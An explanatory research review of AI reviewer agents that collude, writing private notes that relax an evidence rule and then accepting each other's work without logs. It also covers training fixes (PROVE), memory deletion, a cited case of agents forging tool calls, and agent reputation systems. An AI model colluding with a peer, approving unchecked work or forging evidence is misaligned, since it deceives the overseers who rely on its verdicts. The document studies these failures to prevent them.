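Notes like this usually came before the change in behaviour. In the records that Shi and colleagues published, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8% of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

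"Collusion" usually implies an agreement, but many of these pairs never made one. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) repeated the game with three other models. Some pairs openly agreed to accept summaries, but pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents never did, so each agent must have relaxed the rule on its own. Cahyono considers this a reasonable response to a rule that nobody could satisfy. But a reviewer that accepts everything never catches a mistake, even though it is right 87% of the time.

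### Why a penalty for bad approvals is hard to set

A developer could train reviewers on the outcome but add an extra penalty, λ, for approving bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, except that accepting incorrect work earns −(1 + λ). Without the log, the average rewards are:

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting earns more whenever 2p is greater than (1 − p)(2 + λ). To make rejection the better choice, the penalty must therefore satisfy:

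λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

| How often the other agent's work is correct | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | more than 1 |
| 87% | more than 11.4 |
| 95% | more than 36 |
| 99% | more than 196 |

As agents improve, bad approvals become rarer, so the penalty for each one has to be larger to outweigh the gains from accepting. The developer also has to know p, which varies between tasks and changes during training. A very large penalty brings back the noise problem of team rewards, because a few rare failures dominate the training signal.

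### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns more than accepting no matter how reliable the other agent is, so the developer doesn't need to know p. A correct verdict made with the log earns 1, so an agent that obtains the log and judges it well earns more than one that rejects everything.

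A program checks whether the log has arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and testing whether at least 99% of them appear exactly in the other agent's messages. This avoids the biases of AI judges.

The agents never see this reward. During training they still receive the game's points and verdict reviews, so they must learn to follow the rule despite feedback that says they were wrong. Only the calculation that updates the weights uses the new reward, and it assigns a separate one to each thing an agent writes:

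| What the agent writes | Reward used in training |
|---|---|
| A verdict | The reward for that verdict |
| A message | The average reward for both agents' verdicts |
| A private note | The reward for the agent's verdict in the next episode |
| Work on its own task | +1 if its answer is correct, −1 if not |

During training, PROVE compares each of these with its counterpart in other runs of the same tasks, instead of scoring whole runs. Suppose an agent accepts without the log once in one run and twice in each of three others, so the runs total −1, −2, −2 and −2. With whole-run scores, GRPO would give everything in the first run, including the unsupported acceptance, an advantage of +1.7. PROVE compares that acceptance only with verdicts at the same point in the other runs. Its advantage is negative if any of those verdicts was a rejection, and zero if all were acceptances.

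### What training changed

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each, some of which allowed the agents to send complete logs. They then tested it on ten new sequences of tasks, each ten episodes long.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
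| Agents' own tasks completed correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows cover the game with short messages, and the last also includes games in which the log could be sent. Task success did not change by a statistically detectable amount, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a small loss is possible. In the four episodes beyond the length used in training, mutual acceptance without the log fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

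PROVE had to reward the agents' own work as well as their reviews. After four of the twelve training updates, a version without the reward for work completed 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for full PROVE and 85.8% for the untrained model. The agents use the same weights to do the work and to review it, so training only the reviews can make the work worse.

The trained agents still received misleading feedback but were less likely to act on it. When the game marked a rejection wrong, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, compared with 32% for the trained model. After such a note, the untrained model accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for the trained model. Both trained agents accepted in only one episode, in which one had planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Both went back to rejecting in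 the next episode.

### Is the trained agent only rejecting more?

The version of the game in which agents can send the complete log is the better test, because an agent that rejects everything would do perfectly in the version with short messages. Once the log had arrived, the trained model accepted in 92.3% of cases and the untrained model in 92.0%. With training, acceptances of correct work with the log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of all verdicts, and acceptances without it fell from 47.5% to 33.0%. The 33.0% is partly due to the strict check, which fails a complete log if the agent pastes it in a slightly different format.

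There is weaker evidence that the trained model reviews work better. Over both versions of the game, the share of incorrect work it rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%. But most of that gain comes from the games with short messages, where it rejected almost everything. When logs could be sent, the share, calculated from the published figures, rose only from 31% (8 of 26 pieces of incorrect work) to 46% (13 of 28). PROVE's program confirms that the evidence arrived, but the reviewer still has to interpret it correctly.

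The training also held up against an untrained partner. A trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its untrained partner did so in 69.0%. Changing the wording of the rule or the length of the messages made little difference either. In these tests, which lasted six episodes, the figures show how often both agents accepted without the log:

| Change to the game | Untrained model | Trained model |
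|---|---|---|
| Rule reworded | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Messages of up to 100 characters | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Messages of up to 400 characters | 51.7% | 1.7% |

These are still variations on one game between two agents, and the results come from one training run of one model. The method needs a rule that states what evidence a decision requires, and a program that can check whether the evidence arrived. It could enforce "approve the code only after the tests pass" but not "approve the report only if its argument is sound", because a program can't reliably check whether an argument is sound. The agents must also be unable to forge or change the evidence. Luo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents forged tool calls in their own transcripts. They suggest digitally signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

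### Deleting memory, and other changes to the deployment

A company can change the agents' memory, their incentives or the way they communicate instead of training them. Shi and colleagues found that limiting the agents' history reduced collusion. Cahyono tested this and other remedies on pairs that had already begun to accept each other's work. He saved 15 of their histories for each model and continued each one under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

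| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A notice that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A penalty of 10 points for each acceptance without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message explaining the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and past messages disappear | 0% | 100% | 45% |
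| Rewards stop and all memory disappears | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards continue but all memory disappears | 12% | 79% | 16% |

The penalty should have worked if the agents were responding only to their current rewards. With a partner that is right 87% of the time, it lowers the average reward for accepting from 8.7 to −1.3, while rejecting still earns 1.3. But each test lasted only four episodes, and the agents' memories held many cases in which accepting had earned a reward. PROVE also penalises acceptance without the log, but does so during training, when the model's weights change. This may be why it works while the penalty during deployment had little effect, though the two experiments used different models.

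Deleting all memory stopped the behaviour immediately, but the agents learn it again if the misleading feedback continues. DeepSeek pairs were soon accepting each other's work in most episodes. The agents also lose whatever else they had learned. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, after the game marked a rejection as wrong, a trained agent planned to ask for the log in exact pieces that it could join together. An agent without memory could not carry that plan into the next episode.

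Replacing one of the two agents was not enough either. When rewards had stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, but the agent that stayed still accepted work without it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When rewards continued, many pairs went back to accepting each other's work, and for two of the three models this happened faster than it did between two new agents.

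Removing the message limit worked best. Agents had been ignoring the rule, but when Cahyono told them that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work to test them, they accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Developers should therefore first check whether agents can follow the rule. Training agents to obey an impossible rule can do harm, since PROVE's agents rejected nearly all the correct work in the games with short messages. Training makes more sense when logs are only occasionally missing, or when the developer can't find or fix the cause.

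### Acceptance and ratings by agent users

Outside experiments, there is little evidence on whether feedback from agents improves other agents' work. The largest body of data comes from code review. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million code changes that AI agents proposed between January 2024 and April 2026. AI tools had reviewed at least 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of AI-reviewed changes rose from under 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. In 45,269 cases, a reviewer was a different product from the author. People may have reviewed many of these changes too, and the study doesn't measure whether the AI reviews were right.

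Whether a code change is accepted seems to be a poor measure of how good its review was. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) scored 7,416 comments by AI reviewers for relevance, clarity and conciseness. The scores had no meaningful association with whether the change was accepted or how long the decision took. On this evidence, a developer who rewarded reviewers whenever a change was accepted would reward good and bad comments about equally.

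By May 2026, agents had received more than 150,000 ratings under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that about 99% of them came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label, so even honest ratings can't simply be averaged.

Votes on Moltbook, the social network for agents, are a poor guide to quality. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score three comments from each of 5,000 agents. The scores barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). A second AI judge largely agreed with the first, though the two could share biases.

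Researchers disagree about whether these votes change what agents do. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents largely ignored community feedback. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agents posted more after their most upvoted post and drifted away from the interests in their profiles. But part of the increase in posting could appear even if agents ignored votes, because an early post has more time to collect votes and more of an agent's posts come after it. *Form Without Function* (2026) attributes most changes in behaviour on the site to changes in the agents' instructions. Hard limits changed agents' behaviour overnight, while softer guidance had little effect.

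Some newer designs base ratings more closely on experience. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), a simulated shopping agent compares what a platform claimed before a purchase with the user's review afterwards. It stores the result in memory and trusts a platform less if its claims have been wrong. Since the agent relies only on its own user's purchases, outsiders can't flood it with fake ratings, but it learns nothing about a platform until that user has bought something there.

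Cairn, the system that Chard and colleagues built, pools ratings so that agents can learn from one another's experience. A new agent or tool starts with a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one rating of 0 lowers it only to 0.458. Ten such ratings at once would lower it to 0.18. Ratings lose half their influence every three days, so the score of a tool that has improved can recover.

In simulations, Cairn worked while most raters were honest and failed abruptly once honest raters lost their majority. It identified nearly all the bad agents when other agents sometimes still chose low-scoring partners. When agents avoided every low-scoring partner, the bad agents received no new ratings, their old ratings faded, and Cairn could no longer identify them reliably.
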